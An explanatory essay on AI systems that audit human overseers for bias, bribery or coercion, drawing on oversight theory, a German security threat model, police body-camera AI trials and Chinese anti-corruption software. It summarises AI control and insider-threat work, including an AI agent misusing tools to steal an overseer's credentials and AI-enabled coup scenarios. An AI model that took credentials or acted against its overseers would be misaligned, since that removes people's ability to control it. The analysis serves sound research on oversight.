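# AI systems that audit human overseers for bias or coercion

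## The proposal and the threats it answers

An observer AI monitors how human overseers do their job and reports signs of bias or coercion. An overseer's job is to check the decisions of a system or another person and to intervene when those decisions are wrong. Examples include a radiologist who reviews an AI tool's reading of a brain scan and an employee whose signature releases a new AI model. Law and company policy rely heavily on such people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. But an overseer may be prejudiced, or an outsider may bribe or threaten them. The resulting decision would still come from the authorized person through the usual channel. An observer AI is meant to distinguish such decisions from honest ones.

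### What an overseer does, and what can go wrong

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The overseer monitors and intervenes in a loop, gathering information, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, acting, and then watching the effect. In one example, an AI tool flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist may override a single reading, a clinical safety officer may look across many scans for a slow decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer may order the vendor to retrain the model.

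Whether oversight reduces risk depends partly on the overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs causal power, meaning some action that changes what the system does or what follows from it; an overseer whose only control is a broken stop button lacks it. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. They need self-control, defined as the ability to decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. They also need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of the people affected. On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. All four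 come in degrees, and how much is enough varies with the setting.

Coercion is control of an overseer's decisions through threats or pressure, and it undermines self-control. Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with more mundane cases, such as severe sleep deprivation, drugs, a seizure, or a job so dull that the mind wanders. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, apply the condition to threats, reasoning that another agent then steers what the overseer does. The condition does not quite fit, because a reviewer whose family has received threats can still press the stop button and so, on a literal reading of the definition, keeps their self-control. They have lost the freedom "in a relevant sense" that Sterz and colleagues also require but do not define.

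Bribery controls an overseer through reward. It changes what the overseer wants, so it undermines fitting intentions and can leave the other conditions intact. This matters for detection because a bribed overseer has a strong incentive to keep quiet and make the record look normal, whereas an overseer coerced by threats may still want to do the job properly and may raise the alarm if there is a safe way to do so.

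Bias is a systematic skew in an overseer's decisions that the merits of the cases do not explain, and it needs no attacker. It can damage more than one condition. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, which is a failure of intentions. They also discuss automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. This mainly erodes epistemic access, and it becomes more likely the better the machine performs, since a person who has seen no errors for months rationally turns to other tasks. An anchoring effect can do similar damage, as when a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending starts to notice the facts that agree with it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that automation bias stems partly from motivation and from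 how an organisation arranges the work, so a hospital or a company can produce biased overseers without anyone intending it.

### The German threat model

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* is the most systematic treatment of oversight as a target for attack. Five of its seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper uses threat modelling, a routine method in computer security in which analysts draw the system, list what needs protecting, work out how an attacker could reach it, and choose defences. Unusually, the paper treats the whole oversight arrangement, including the people, as if it were an IT application.

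Their data-flow diagram has six nodes. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive outputs. The AI system sends operating data to the overseers, who send back interventions such as corrections or a shutdown command. The overseers' own software also takes in the operating data and gives them decision support. Users can report problems to the overseers directly. A "superior", usually management, sends the overseers instructions and receives their reports. An external advisory board sends the overseers guidelines.

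Five privilege boundaries cross this diagram, marking where the right to act on or intervene in the system changes. They separate users from the AI system, users from overseers, the AI system from overseers, overseers from the superior, and overseers from the advisory board. Overseers are at four of the five boundaries, which partly explains why they would be an attractive target. The assets to protect are login credentials, user data, the three standard goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability), and the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues.

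Ditz and colleagues sort the threats with STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. One spoofing threat is an attacker who obtains an overseer's password through a fake email and then acts in the overseer's name. The paper counts this as a loss of self-control and notes that a misbehaving AI agent with access to the wrong tools could also take the credentials. Coercion and bribery get one paragraph under repudiation, which covers prohibited operations that exploit a system's poor ability to track who did what. An attacker could force or pay an overseer to do something forbidden, and an overseer who can edit the log files could then hide it.

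Filing coercion there makes it look like a logging problem, which seems only partly right. Even if nobody can edit the logs, the record of a coerced approval will show a genuine employee, logged in with genuine credentials, making a decision they have the authority to make. Only the reason for the decision is wrong, and the log does not contain it.

The paper lists six countermeasures as a minimum set: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about software components and training data, training of the overseers, and red teaming, in which an independent group plays the attacker. It relies on red teaming, transparency and training to counter repudiation threats. The training addresses coercion and bribery most directly. It would teach overseers to recognise manipulation and work under stress. It comes with procedures for escalating a threat, secure whistleblowing channels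 and rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

None of these measures amounts to an AI that monitors the overseers. Escalation and whistleblowing work only if the overseer, or someone nearby, chooses to speak up. Red teaming tests whether an attack could succeed but doesn't show whether one is succeeding now. An intrusion detection system is closer, since it has sensors, a database and a module that analyses the data for incidents. But it looks for break-ins on computers and networks, and there is no break-in to detect when a threatened employee works at their own desk. No countermeasure on the list compares an overseer's decisions with what the cases called for. The paper also mentions amplified oversight, which uses AI to simplify a task until a human can supervise it, but that AI would assist the overseer rather than audit them, and the paper predicts that it would become a target too.

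The superior at the top of the diagram has the right to instruct overseers, but the discussion of coercion also fails to consider a superior who abuses that right. The paper's appendix comes closer to this problem with a case from eye medicine, where the same doctors use a diagnostic AI and oversee it. A doctor might not flag a problem if doing so would expose the doctor's own mistake. The proposed remedy is to spread oversight over several layers of people, which European law also does in places.

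### Four design choices

The term "observer AI" could cover systems ranging from a monthly spreadsheet check to a wristband that stops a person from signing. These systems would differ mainly in what data they receive, what they compare it with, who gets their alerts, and whether they can only report or can also block actions.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at an AI company must sign off before the company releases a model. She receives a test report showing that the model gave real help with breaking into computer networks. She has sent back two earlier models over similar results, but she approves this one within ten minutes of opening the file.

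The easiest data to collect are the overseer's decisions, when she made them, and which documents she opened. These can show that an approval was quick and unusual for her. Messages on company accounts might include a note from an executive who wants her signature by evening. Heart rate and strain in the voice are more direct signs of the fear that a threat may cause, but monitoring them is far more intrusive. A threat made in person outside her house would not appear in any of these records, except through its effects on her body or her work. Bias is systematic, so it should show up in a long enough run of decisions even when each looks defensible, whereas coercion may affect only one decision in a career.

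The auditing AI could compare the reviewer's conduct with her own past conduct. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known human insiders, meaning trusted people who betray that trust, turned harmful after they had joined the organisation. If compromised overseers are similar, many will have left an honest record to compare with. This comparison fails if the reviewer's judgement was skewed from the first day, and comparing her with colleagues fails if they share the skew. Comparing her conduct with her official duties would expose an employee who strays outside the job, but the reviewer is acting within hers.

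A firmer standard is the planted test case, a case with a known right answer that someone secretly mixes into the real work. It would also allow a finer measurement than a count of errors. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal about debates in which AI systems argue before a human judge, suggests modelling the judge with signal detection theory. For the release reviewer, let H be the share of unsafe models that she blocks and F the share of safe models that she blocks. With z as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, her ability to tell the two apart is

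d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her threshold for blocking is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

If a reviewer blocks 84% of unsafe models and 16% of safe ones, d′ is about 2 and c is about 0. If she later blocks 50% and 2%, d′ is still about 2 but c has risen to about 1, which means she distinguishes safe from unsafe models as well as before but is much readier to approve them. Pressure, a bribe, or a new company policy that openly accepts more risk would each produce that pattern. A reviewer who signs off on four models a year would need years of planted cases before the estimates were reliable.

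The alert recipient is the person or body that receives the observer's reports and can act on them. In the German diagram, information about overseers goes to the superior. If the reviewer signed because her superior pressured her, the alert would reach only the person responsible. A better recipient would be a second reviewer outside her reporting line, a committee of the board, or, if the executives are under suspicion, an outside auditor. The recipient also needs enough context to judge the alert. If the testing team had told the reviewer that morning that the worrying result came from a faulty test, her ten-minute approval was sound and the alert is a false alarm.

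An AI observer that can only report lets a model release go ahead while somebody reads its alert. One that can block could hold the release until a second person signs off. Holding a release by mistake seems to do little harm beyond some delay and embarrassment. The same power over a decision to halt a model would be dangerous, because anyone who corrupted the observer could keep a harmful system running over the overseer's objection. So it seems sensible to let an observer delay approvals but never a decision to halt a model.

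Even an observer that only reports can change what it measures. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they expect the override to be hard to explain. An observer that queries every unusual decision would push overseers towards the usual one, unless its comparisons are good. Where the usual decision is to accept the machine's output, this would add automation bias.

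### Who has proposed it

Little has been written on this exact proposal. None of the works discussed here proposes an AI system that audits overseers for both bias and coercion, with worked-out answers to the four design choices. There are a handful of related proposals, most only a few paragraphs long.

The closest proposal is *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a June 2024 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It addresses the risk that employees of AI companies abuse their access. Companies already guard against this by having several engineers approve a sensitive command, or by having a colleague review code, but both methods take human labour, as *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* points out. The Redwood essay proposes that an AI read every command an employee types, with its context,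 before the command runs. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts someone else at the company. If it looks only somewhat suspicious, the AI flags it for later review without telling the employee. The essay outlines what the AI would see, whom it would alert and when it could block a command. But the system is aimed at data theft and sabotage, and would not catch a skewed judgement on a safety report. The essay also assumes that the AI is not trying to subvert the security measures, which sets aside much of the regress objection that every auditor needs a further auditor.

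Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, is stronger on who the recipients should be. It treats senior executives as the most serious insider threat and calls for security measures that work even against them. It recommends that AI companies log how insiders use AI and check whether the patterns fit each person's role and duties. It also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which an AI system alerts independent stakeholders if someone asks it for help with a coup. This would catch an overseer who misuses AI, but not one who signs what they are told to.

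Martin and Mercer, who write from personnel security and AI research, come closest to naming the general idea. Their list of ways AI could help defend organisations includes the "continuous in-trust assurance of people", meaning checks that look for anomalous behaviour among staff who already have access. They recognise that outsiders coerce some insiders. The suggestion is part of one sentence in a paper mainly about the opposite problem, AI systems as insiders. They also acknowledge that their field still struggles to find valid predictors of human insider risk, and an observer AI would have the same difficulty.

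Most of the related work is about scrutinizing AI systems rather than their human overseers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes how the US government judges people against common guidelines before giving them classified information, vets them continuously, and monitors user activity on all classified networks. The paper aims to adapt those measures to AI models. The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society at George Mason University likewise describes AI that audits other AI.

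Researchers on human oversight have seen the need to monitor it but have not proposed using AI to audit overseers. Gaube and colleagues call for methods to evaluate and monitor how well oversight works, but leave open what those methods should be. They cite the German threat model as evidence that oversight can itself become a target. This work comes from a small circle of researchers. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-authored that paper, the threat model and the 2024 paper that set out the four conditions. Evidence about whether an observer AI would work has to come from systems that already watch other people in authority.

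## AI review of police body-camera recordings

The best evidence comes from policing. American police officers can stop, search and arrest people, and body cameras now record most of those encounters. Michael White, a researcher at Arizona State University, said in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that departments often review less than 5% of their footage. In 2021 the Chicago company Truleo began selling software that reviews all of a department's footage and reports on individual officers. Truleo said about 30 agencies were using the software by September 2024, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

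Strictly speaking, the overseers are sergeants and lieutenants, not the patrol officers they supervise, who mostly make decisions rather than check other people's. Some of the evidence from New York concerns these supervisors.

### How Truleo works

Axios' *New AI tool instantly analyzes police bodycam footage* (2023) describes software that transcribes a department's camera audio each day. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) explains how programs of this kind work. A speech recognition algorithm breaks the audio into phonemes, the smallest units of sound in speech, and calculates which words and sentences they most probably form. Language software trained on large collections of text then corrects the draft. Finally, the program searches the corrected text for keywords and patterns.

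The software also has to identify who is speaking, because a threat from an officer matters differently from a threat by the person under arrest. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, said in Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) that the company's software separates the two voices and focuses on the officer's.

It then scores the words. Truleo (2022) lists eight components, which it chose with graduates of the FBI National Academy, a training programme for police managers. They are formality, politeness, explanation, gratitude, profanity, directed profanity, threats and insults. The software weights the components and adds them up into a score for professionalism or for risk:

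score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the amount of one component in the transcript and each w is that component's weight. The company's announcement doesn't include the weights. Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’* cites an example from Truleo's website in which a polite request for a driving licence counts as good and a threat to break someone's legs counts as bad. The software also labels events such as frisks and pursuits. It analyses only words, so it ignores tone of voice and can detect physical force only if someone's words reveal it.

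Truleo's software alerts supervisors to slurs, threats or insults within hours. When an officer stays polite after someone refuses an order, it emails praise to the officer and the officer's sergeant. In Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, which has a department of 14 officers, police chief Ken Truver receives a list of incidents at six every evening. He told MIT Technology Review that he had found no untoward behaviour. Truver is not a neutral customer, because he agreed to join Truleo's board of advisers in 2022.

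Truleo evaluates every officer with the same fixed formula. It sends its alerts to the officer's superiors and cannot block anything.

### The randomized trials

Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led trials in two large agencies, the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), in the journal *Criminology*, reports both trials. The researchers assigned officers at random and preregistered the trials, recording their plans before they had results. The best-known figures come from an earlier executive summary, which the Denver Post described in *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024).

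The Aurora trial ran from July to December 2023 and covered 124,443 videos. One group of officers received no feedback from Truleo, a second could look up their own scores, and a third heard about their scores from their supervisors. According to the summary, profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers. The fall was 48% in the group that checked its own scores and 67% in the group that heard from supervisors. The 57% figure probably describes only the officers who got feedback, since it lies about halfway between the figures for those two groups.

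All three percentages compare officers with their own earlier record, and the summary did not say what happened in the control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the software. Aurora's police were under court-ordered reform at the time, after Colorado's attorney general had found a pattern of racially biased policing, so language might have improved anyway. If the control officers' rate had fallen by 40% over the same months, they would have had 60 incidents for every 100 at the start, compared with 43 for the other officers, and the software would account for a 28% reduction relative to the controls. The journal article does report a significant reduction in Aurora, which supports a real effect on the score, but the 57% figure does not measure the size of that effect.

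In Richland County, the trial covered 180 officers over six months. Encounters that counted as highly professional rose by 82%. For an encounter to count, the officer had to use appropriate language and explain an action, such as a frisk, before taking it. The summary included no results on unprofessional language in the county.

The journal article calls the findings "mixed but positive". Aurora improved at the bottom of the scale and Richland County at the top, which the article attributes to Aurora being under outside supervision and Richland County not. This explanation is plausible, since Aurora may have had more bad language to reduce, but two agencies are too few to establish it. The trial also measured several outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would change by chance.

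*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports on a third, smaller trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona, which had just under 100 officers between them. The researchers gave Truleo to randomly chosen officers for six months and compared them with the rest. Officers with Truleo earned more ratings of high professionalism in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. A trial with two groups of fifty has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one, so this result doesn't contradict the other two.

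The Arizona team also counted uses of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the two departments, though that result was sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons.

### What the professionalism score measures

In Arizona the auditing software also produced the main outcome measure, "Truleo-generated professionalism". The same is very probably true of Aurora and Richland County, because people could hardly have scored 124,443 videos by hand and the outcomes match Truleo's own categories.

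This matters because the officers in the feedback groups could learn how the scoring worked. Ordinary transcription errors should affect both groups about equally, so in a randomized comparison they mostly add noise. Learning the formula affects only the officers who see their scores:

measured effect = change in conduct + change in skill at earning points

A trial that uses the software's own score cannot separate the two terms.

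There is good evidence that some officers tailor what they say to the software. Adams told NHPR that officers earn professionalism points when they use more than 25 words to explain something, and that some officers admitted to playing by the software's rules. White, who ran the Arizona trial with Aili Malm, told Arnold Ventures that officers there were "acutely aware" of what they could say to get an email of praise.

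Adams wondered whether this was a problem if officers behaved better without changing their attitudes. White answered that longer explanations are themselves an improvement, because research suggests that encounters escalate less when officers communicate more. This seems right for explanations, since a driver who hears why she has been stopped benefits whatever the officer's motive. But none of the eight components measures whether the stop was lawful, so an officer who politely explains an illegal search in thirty words can still score well.

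MIT Technology Review points out that officers can also turn the camera off, or "forget" to turn it on. If an officer swore only when the camera was off, a count of recorded profanity would show an improvement.

Outcomes measured independently of the software would be stronger evidence. Uses of force and complaints come closest, although officers write the force reports themselves. People could also score a sample of the same videos. *Artificial intelligence in police research* describes such a comparison for TrustStat, a rival product from Polis Solutions. Human coders had already watched hundreds of clips from Virginia Beach, Virginia, for a randomized trial of de-escalation training. The researchers ran the same footage through TrustStat without indicating which officers had received the training.

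The two sets of scores agreed only loosely. Officers who repeated commands more often, as counted by the human coders, got lower respect scores from the software, with a correlation of −0.38. The correlation between empathy and respect was 0.22. TrustStat's clarity score rose when officers issued more commands and fell when the coders noted empathy. Both methods favoured the training. The human coders found that trained officers repeated commands less and tried to start a conversation more often, while the software rated them calmer and more respectful.

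Polis Solutions designed both the training and the software that scored it, and refused to explain the scoring, citing trade secrets. Nothing suggests that the company skewed the scores, but nobody outside it could check. The researchers recommend such tools only as a first pass.

### The New York stop analysis

A study in New York avoids much of this difficulty because legal experts supplied the right answers. In 2013 a federal court found that the city's police had made unconstitutional stops and engaged in racial profiling, and appointed a monitor. In *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, the current monitor, Denerstein (2026), submitted an analysis by Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp, Dan Sutton and Jennifer Eberhardt, who built their own models and did not use Truleo.

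New York law distinguishes low-level encounters, in which a person is free to walk away, from stops, in which the officer detains the person. A stop requires reasonable suspicion of a crime, and the officer must file a report. An officer who labels a stop a low-level encounter avoids the report and most of the scrutiny that follows.

The researchers had 1,702 encounters from spring 2022 that retired judges had assessed, and 1,156 from 2022 to 2024 that the monitor's team had audited. They transcribed the recordings and trained models to predict the experts' verdicts from words and short phrases. They trained each model on 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%. They balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time.

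| Task | Source of the right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell stops from low-level encounters where officers had documented both correctly | Retired judges | 91.0% |
| Tell stops from low-level encounters in all the data | Judges and monitor's team | 81.7% |
| Find unreported stops among encounters that officers had labelled low-level | Monitor's team | 72.9% |
| Tell lawful stops from unlawful ones | Retired judges | 71.6% |

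The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) summarizes the accuracy as about 72% to 91%. The top figure is for encounters that officers had documented correctly, where an auditor needs the least help. Accuracy was much lower for finding stops that officers had failed to report and for judging whether a stop was lawful. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because better transcripts and more training data should improve them. They also tried two small pre-trained language models, DistilBERT and ModernBERT, which did no better overall than the simpler methods.

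Even a modest classifier can save an auditor a lot of work. Of the 1,156 encounters the monitor audited, 216 (18.7%) were unreported stops. The researchers ranked the recordings by how much the language resembled that of a stop. If the monitor's team had watched only the top 300, about 36% would have been unreported stops, and the team would have found half of the total with a quarter of the viewing. The rest of the 300 would have been false alarms, which do little harm when a human expert reviews them before anyone acts. The other half of the unreported stops were among the remaining 856 recordings. Some of those stops probably depended on details that a transcript leaves out, such as several officers standing around a person.

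These figures depend on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are in fact bad before any test is applied. If p is the base rate and the model is right with probability a on both good and bad cases, the share of its flags that are correct is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

With an accuracy of 72.9% and a base rate of unreported stops of 18.7%, about 38% of the monitor's flags are correct. But its sample came from encounters with a higher level of suspicion. Across all low-level encounters, the retired judges found unreported stops in only about 3%, and at that base rate about 8% of flags would be correct. An auditor can do better by watching only the highest-ranked recordings, and the researchers expect a larger archive to contain more extreme cases.

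The researchers also suggest that the top 3% of the city's 183,000 monthly low-level recordings, or 5,490, would be almost entirely unreported stops. This seems to come from a mistake. The top seven recordings in their ranking were all unreported stops, but seven is 3% of the 216 unreported stops and only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. Applied to the whole city, 0.6% would be about 1,100 recordings a month. Seven cases are also very few to extrapolate from, as the researchers acknowledge.

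The automatic transcription service, from the camera maker Axon, got about 31 words in every 100 wrong. Its error rate for deciding who was speaking was 0.706, where 0 is perfect. These errors were tolerable for the New York models because they judged each encounter as a whole. A product that scores individual officers needs greater accuracy, since it could attribute a civilian's insult to an officer. Truleo may separate voices better than Axon does, but no independent test of that has appeared alongside the trials.

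Errors matter less when the question is about a whole police force, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in an average unless the model errs more for one group than another. After the researchers controlled for local crime and other factors, the model gave low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic civilians stop probabilities that averaged 5 to 11 percentage points higher than those for encounters with other civilians. This is evidence of bias, but it does not show what any officer intended.

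Some checks hardly needed machine learning. The researchers searched the transcripts of 1,770 encounters in which officers had recorded that they asked for consent to a search. The word "consent" occurred in 12.7% of them and "search" in 46.0%. Officers often asked whether they could "check", or whether the person would "mind", which leaves it unclear what a "no" means. The standard came from the department's own patrol guide, which tells officers to ask in a way that gets a clear yes or no. Such a check is easy to explain to the people it covers. Officers could also easily game it, but one who did so by asking clearly for consent would be following the rule.

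### Why three cities stopped using Truleo

Seattle's police department hired Truleo in 2021 without telling its officers. In December 2022 the department still planned to renew the contract for two years, according to records described in KUOW's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023). The department cancelled the contract on 7 February 2023. Mike Solan, the police union's president, said that he had confronted the chief and that the contract ended the same day.

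The union objected to how the department had introduced the software. Solan told Axios that the software changed officers' working conditions, so the department should have bargained over it first, and that using it in secret amounted to spying. He later told NHPR that he did not oppose Truleo itself. The department, however, said it had ended a "limited pilot" because of reactions to news coverage, in which the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington had raised concerns about the public's privacy.

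The timing drew suspicion. Less than two weeks before the confrontation, a police car had struck and killed a student, Jaahnavi Kandula. The body camera of the union's vice president, Daniel Auderer, recorded him joking about her death on the phone with Solan. MIT Technology Review states that Truleo flagged the recording. KUOW reports in more detail that the remarks only risked being flagged and that a department employee found the video during routine work. It is therefore doubtful that the software caught the remarks. It is also doubtful that the union meant to bury them, because Auderer told investigators he had not known the camera was on.

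Local News Matters reported that police chief Shawny Williams of Vallejo, California, brought in Truleo to build "trust and legitimacy". Officers and their union complained of inaccuracies and labour violations. The union's president, Michael Nichelini, saw the software as a tool for discipline and a substitute for better pay, staffing and leadership. The dispute helped push Williams out, and the department dropped the contract. Press accounts detail the union's objections but not the department's reasons for dropping the contract.

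Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse in March 2024, five months before the trial's first results became public. A city spokesman cited problems with transcription accuracy. If he was right, the same problems affected the data behind the 57%. The departure in January of Art Acevedo, the interim chief who introduced the software, may also have contributed. Acevedo had once been a strategic adviser to Truleo, though he said he had given up his stake before joining the department. Tassone responded to the lapse by calling for the state's attorney general to impose the software on Aurora for the long term.

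In each city the chief could start the monitoring and the department could end it, and no outside body required it to continue. Chinese officials monitored by systems that search for corruption have also pushed back, so resistance is not limited to American unions. The Seattle complaint, at least, had an obvious remedy, which was to tell officers about the software and let them see their scores. White found that officers in the two Arizona departments, where this was the practice, accepted the software with almost no friction.

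Civilians had less say in the analysis than the officers did. When Popular Science asked whether a civilian could opt out, Tassone said he did not know. A month after Seattle cancelled, Truleo (2023) announced a process that removes civilians' data during transcription, which partly answers the objection. But Tassone had also told Popular Science that the software assesses whether a civilian was compliant or upset, which requires analysing what happened to that person. The civil liberties groups worry more broadly that a searchable archive of everyday conversations with the police could be used for purposes other than holding officers to account.

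### Who receives the alerts

Truleo's alerts go to supervisors, and the New York figures give reason to doubt that supervisors' review is enough. In the third quarter of 2024, sergeants and lieutenants who reviewed stop reports judged 3% of stops, 1% of frisks and 7% of searches to be unlawful. In the monitor's sample for the same quarter, the figures were 11%, 26% and 26%. For one set of specialized units in 2022, supervisors had approved every stop, while the monitor found only 63% lawful. These supervisors are themselves human overseers, and they err mostly by approving unlawful stops, frisks and searches.

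Comparing supervisors' verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same kind of case already reveals skewed oversight without AI. A model trained on the experts' decisions could extend that comparison to far more supervisors, but it would also learn the experts' mistakes.

Finding violations rarely led to discipline either. According to the report Denerstein submitted, the department's quality assurance section identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024. Eight led to a formal penalty from a commander, and another 110 to a negative comment on the officer's record. More alerts from an observer AI might change very little in such a department. Tassone told MIT Technology Review that his company has "no idea" what happens after it delivers its findings.

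Outsiders cannot easily evaluate these systems because each department keeps its own data. In *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) assessed Truleo's effect on civil liberties and concluded that it will not reach its full potential while the police have sole control of the footage. They want the law to treat the recordings as "civic data" that belongs to the public. They also call for independent tests of the claimed benefits and for democratic approval before a department deploys such a system. Independence is rare in this small field. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures has funded Truleo, cities that want to use it, the Arizona trial, and the paper by Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues.

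AI review can lead to action when its findings reach someone with a reason to act on them, as happened in a Wisconsin case. Jessa Nicholson Goetz was defending a man charged with sexual assault and received 40 hours of police video before the trial. She ran some of it through JusticeText, a program that transcribes and marks up body-camera recordings for defence lawyers. In one transcript, the lead investigator told the prosecution's witness that he was speaking vaguely because he did not want the conversation on record. Nicholson Goetz asked the court to dismiss the charge, arguing that the police had also failed to preserve evidence. The judge dismissed it in March 2024, finding that the investigator's actions had irreparably damaged the defence.

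## Chinese systems that search for corrupt officials

Truleo's alerts go to police supervisors, who may do little with them. In China, alerts about officials go to the Communist Party's discipline commission, whose job is to investigate and punish those officials. The commission and the state's supervisory agency are one organisation with two names (Cowhig, 2026, *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*). The commission's software searches mainly for bribery.

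### Zero Trust

The best-known system is Zero Trust, described in Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (South China Morning Post, 2019). The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and combined their data into maps of each official's relationships.

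Discipline officials spent many hours tagging suspicious entries in the data to teach the software what to look for. It then searched for events such as a jump in someone's savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It estimated the probability that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the probability passed a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether an official had pocketed the money for a village road.

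According to the article, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012 for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The experiment covered only 30 relatively poor counties and cities far from the centres of power, about 1% of the country. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

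| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Discipline officials in Ningxiang, Hunan, used the system and checked its results before acting | Zhang Yi, an official there |
| Ningxiang was one of the few places still using it, under "enormous pressure" | Zhang Yi |
| The designers chose remote areas to avoid resistance from powerful bureaucrats | An unnamed researcher |
| Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had switched it off | Unnamed researchers; the local authorities did not reply |
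| Officials handed over data only under pressure | An unnamed discipline official in Xiushui, Jiangxi |
| The system caught 8,721 people | The article gives no source |

The last figure is surprisingly high. By the article's estimate, the party had disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide since 2012. One would expect 1% of those cases, or 14,000, in Zero Trust's 30 counties and cities, so the system would have accounted for more than half of them. The system may have been very productive, or the count may include every case in which the software played some part.

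It's also unclear why local governments abandoned it. Futurism understood the newspaper to mean that the AI worked too well, but the researcher Chen quotes said only that those governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Some officials objected that no law or regulation authorised a machine to search sensitive databases. Honest officials would have good reason to raise that objection as well as corrupt ones, much as Seattle's police union had a real complaint about secret monitoring.

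### The Feng Jiang case and the 2026 guidelines

A more recent case in Zhejiang province is better documented because it ended in a conviction. Feng Jiang headed the financing and construction department of the state asset management centre in Jiangshan, a small city. Years earlier, 26 companies had bid for a city lighting contract. Lü (吕, 2026) reports in *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* that local investigators ran the old project through a bidding-supervision system. The winner's credentials and technical standing were unremarkable, yet its marks were far above average. The system warned of "unfair experts" and bid-rigging. Investigators followed up on the warnings and found a payment of 500,000 yuan that the winner's owner had arranged through Feng. In November 2025 a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison.

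The accounts differ on who received the money. Lü says that the owner used Feng to approach the official in charge of the tender. Reuters, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, describes Feng as a middleman who took bribes from bidders to pay off members of tender review committees. *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an interview with the procurement scholar Wang Conghu on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), mentions interference with the experts but does not name the recipients. The official may have passed money or pressure on to the experts, but none of the three accounts confirms this.

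The software flagged a project, and people worked out that Feng was involved. They then rechecked his other projects. In one from 2020, he had written the specifications around a particular company's product in return for more than 200,000 yuan. The discipline commission itself chose to publicise this success in January 2026.

Members of a bid review committee are closer to overseers than patrol officers are. Wang explains that public bodies once picked the company they wanted. Open tendering added a check on that choice by having outside experts score the bids. Bribing the experts removes the check, but the paperwork still looks correct.

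In February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public tendering. According to Reuters, the guidelines call for tools that flag irregularities in documents, supervise review committees' decisions and look for signs of bid-rigging. Disciplinary and law enforcement authorities are to use the results as a "reference". This is close to a national policy of using an observer AI, but only for bribery in public tendering.

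### How software can spot a bought committee

Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) describes a language model in Hefei, Anhui province, that looks for the first signs of corruption by comparing bids that companies should have written independently. In two bids for a sewer pipeline, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos. Companies are unlikely to make the same 44 typos by chance, though those in the same trade may well copy the same standard text.

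Bidding history can also be revealing. Wang gives the example of five or six companies that often bid together, with the same one always winning. If five equally good companies competed in ten tenders, the chance that one of them would win all ten is 5 × (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in two million. The companies may not be equally good, so a streak is a reason to look at the marks.

Suppose that five experts mark each bid out of 100. A single bought expert will tend to disagree with the others, so the software can calculate

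gap = the expert's mark − the average mark from the other experts

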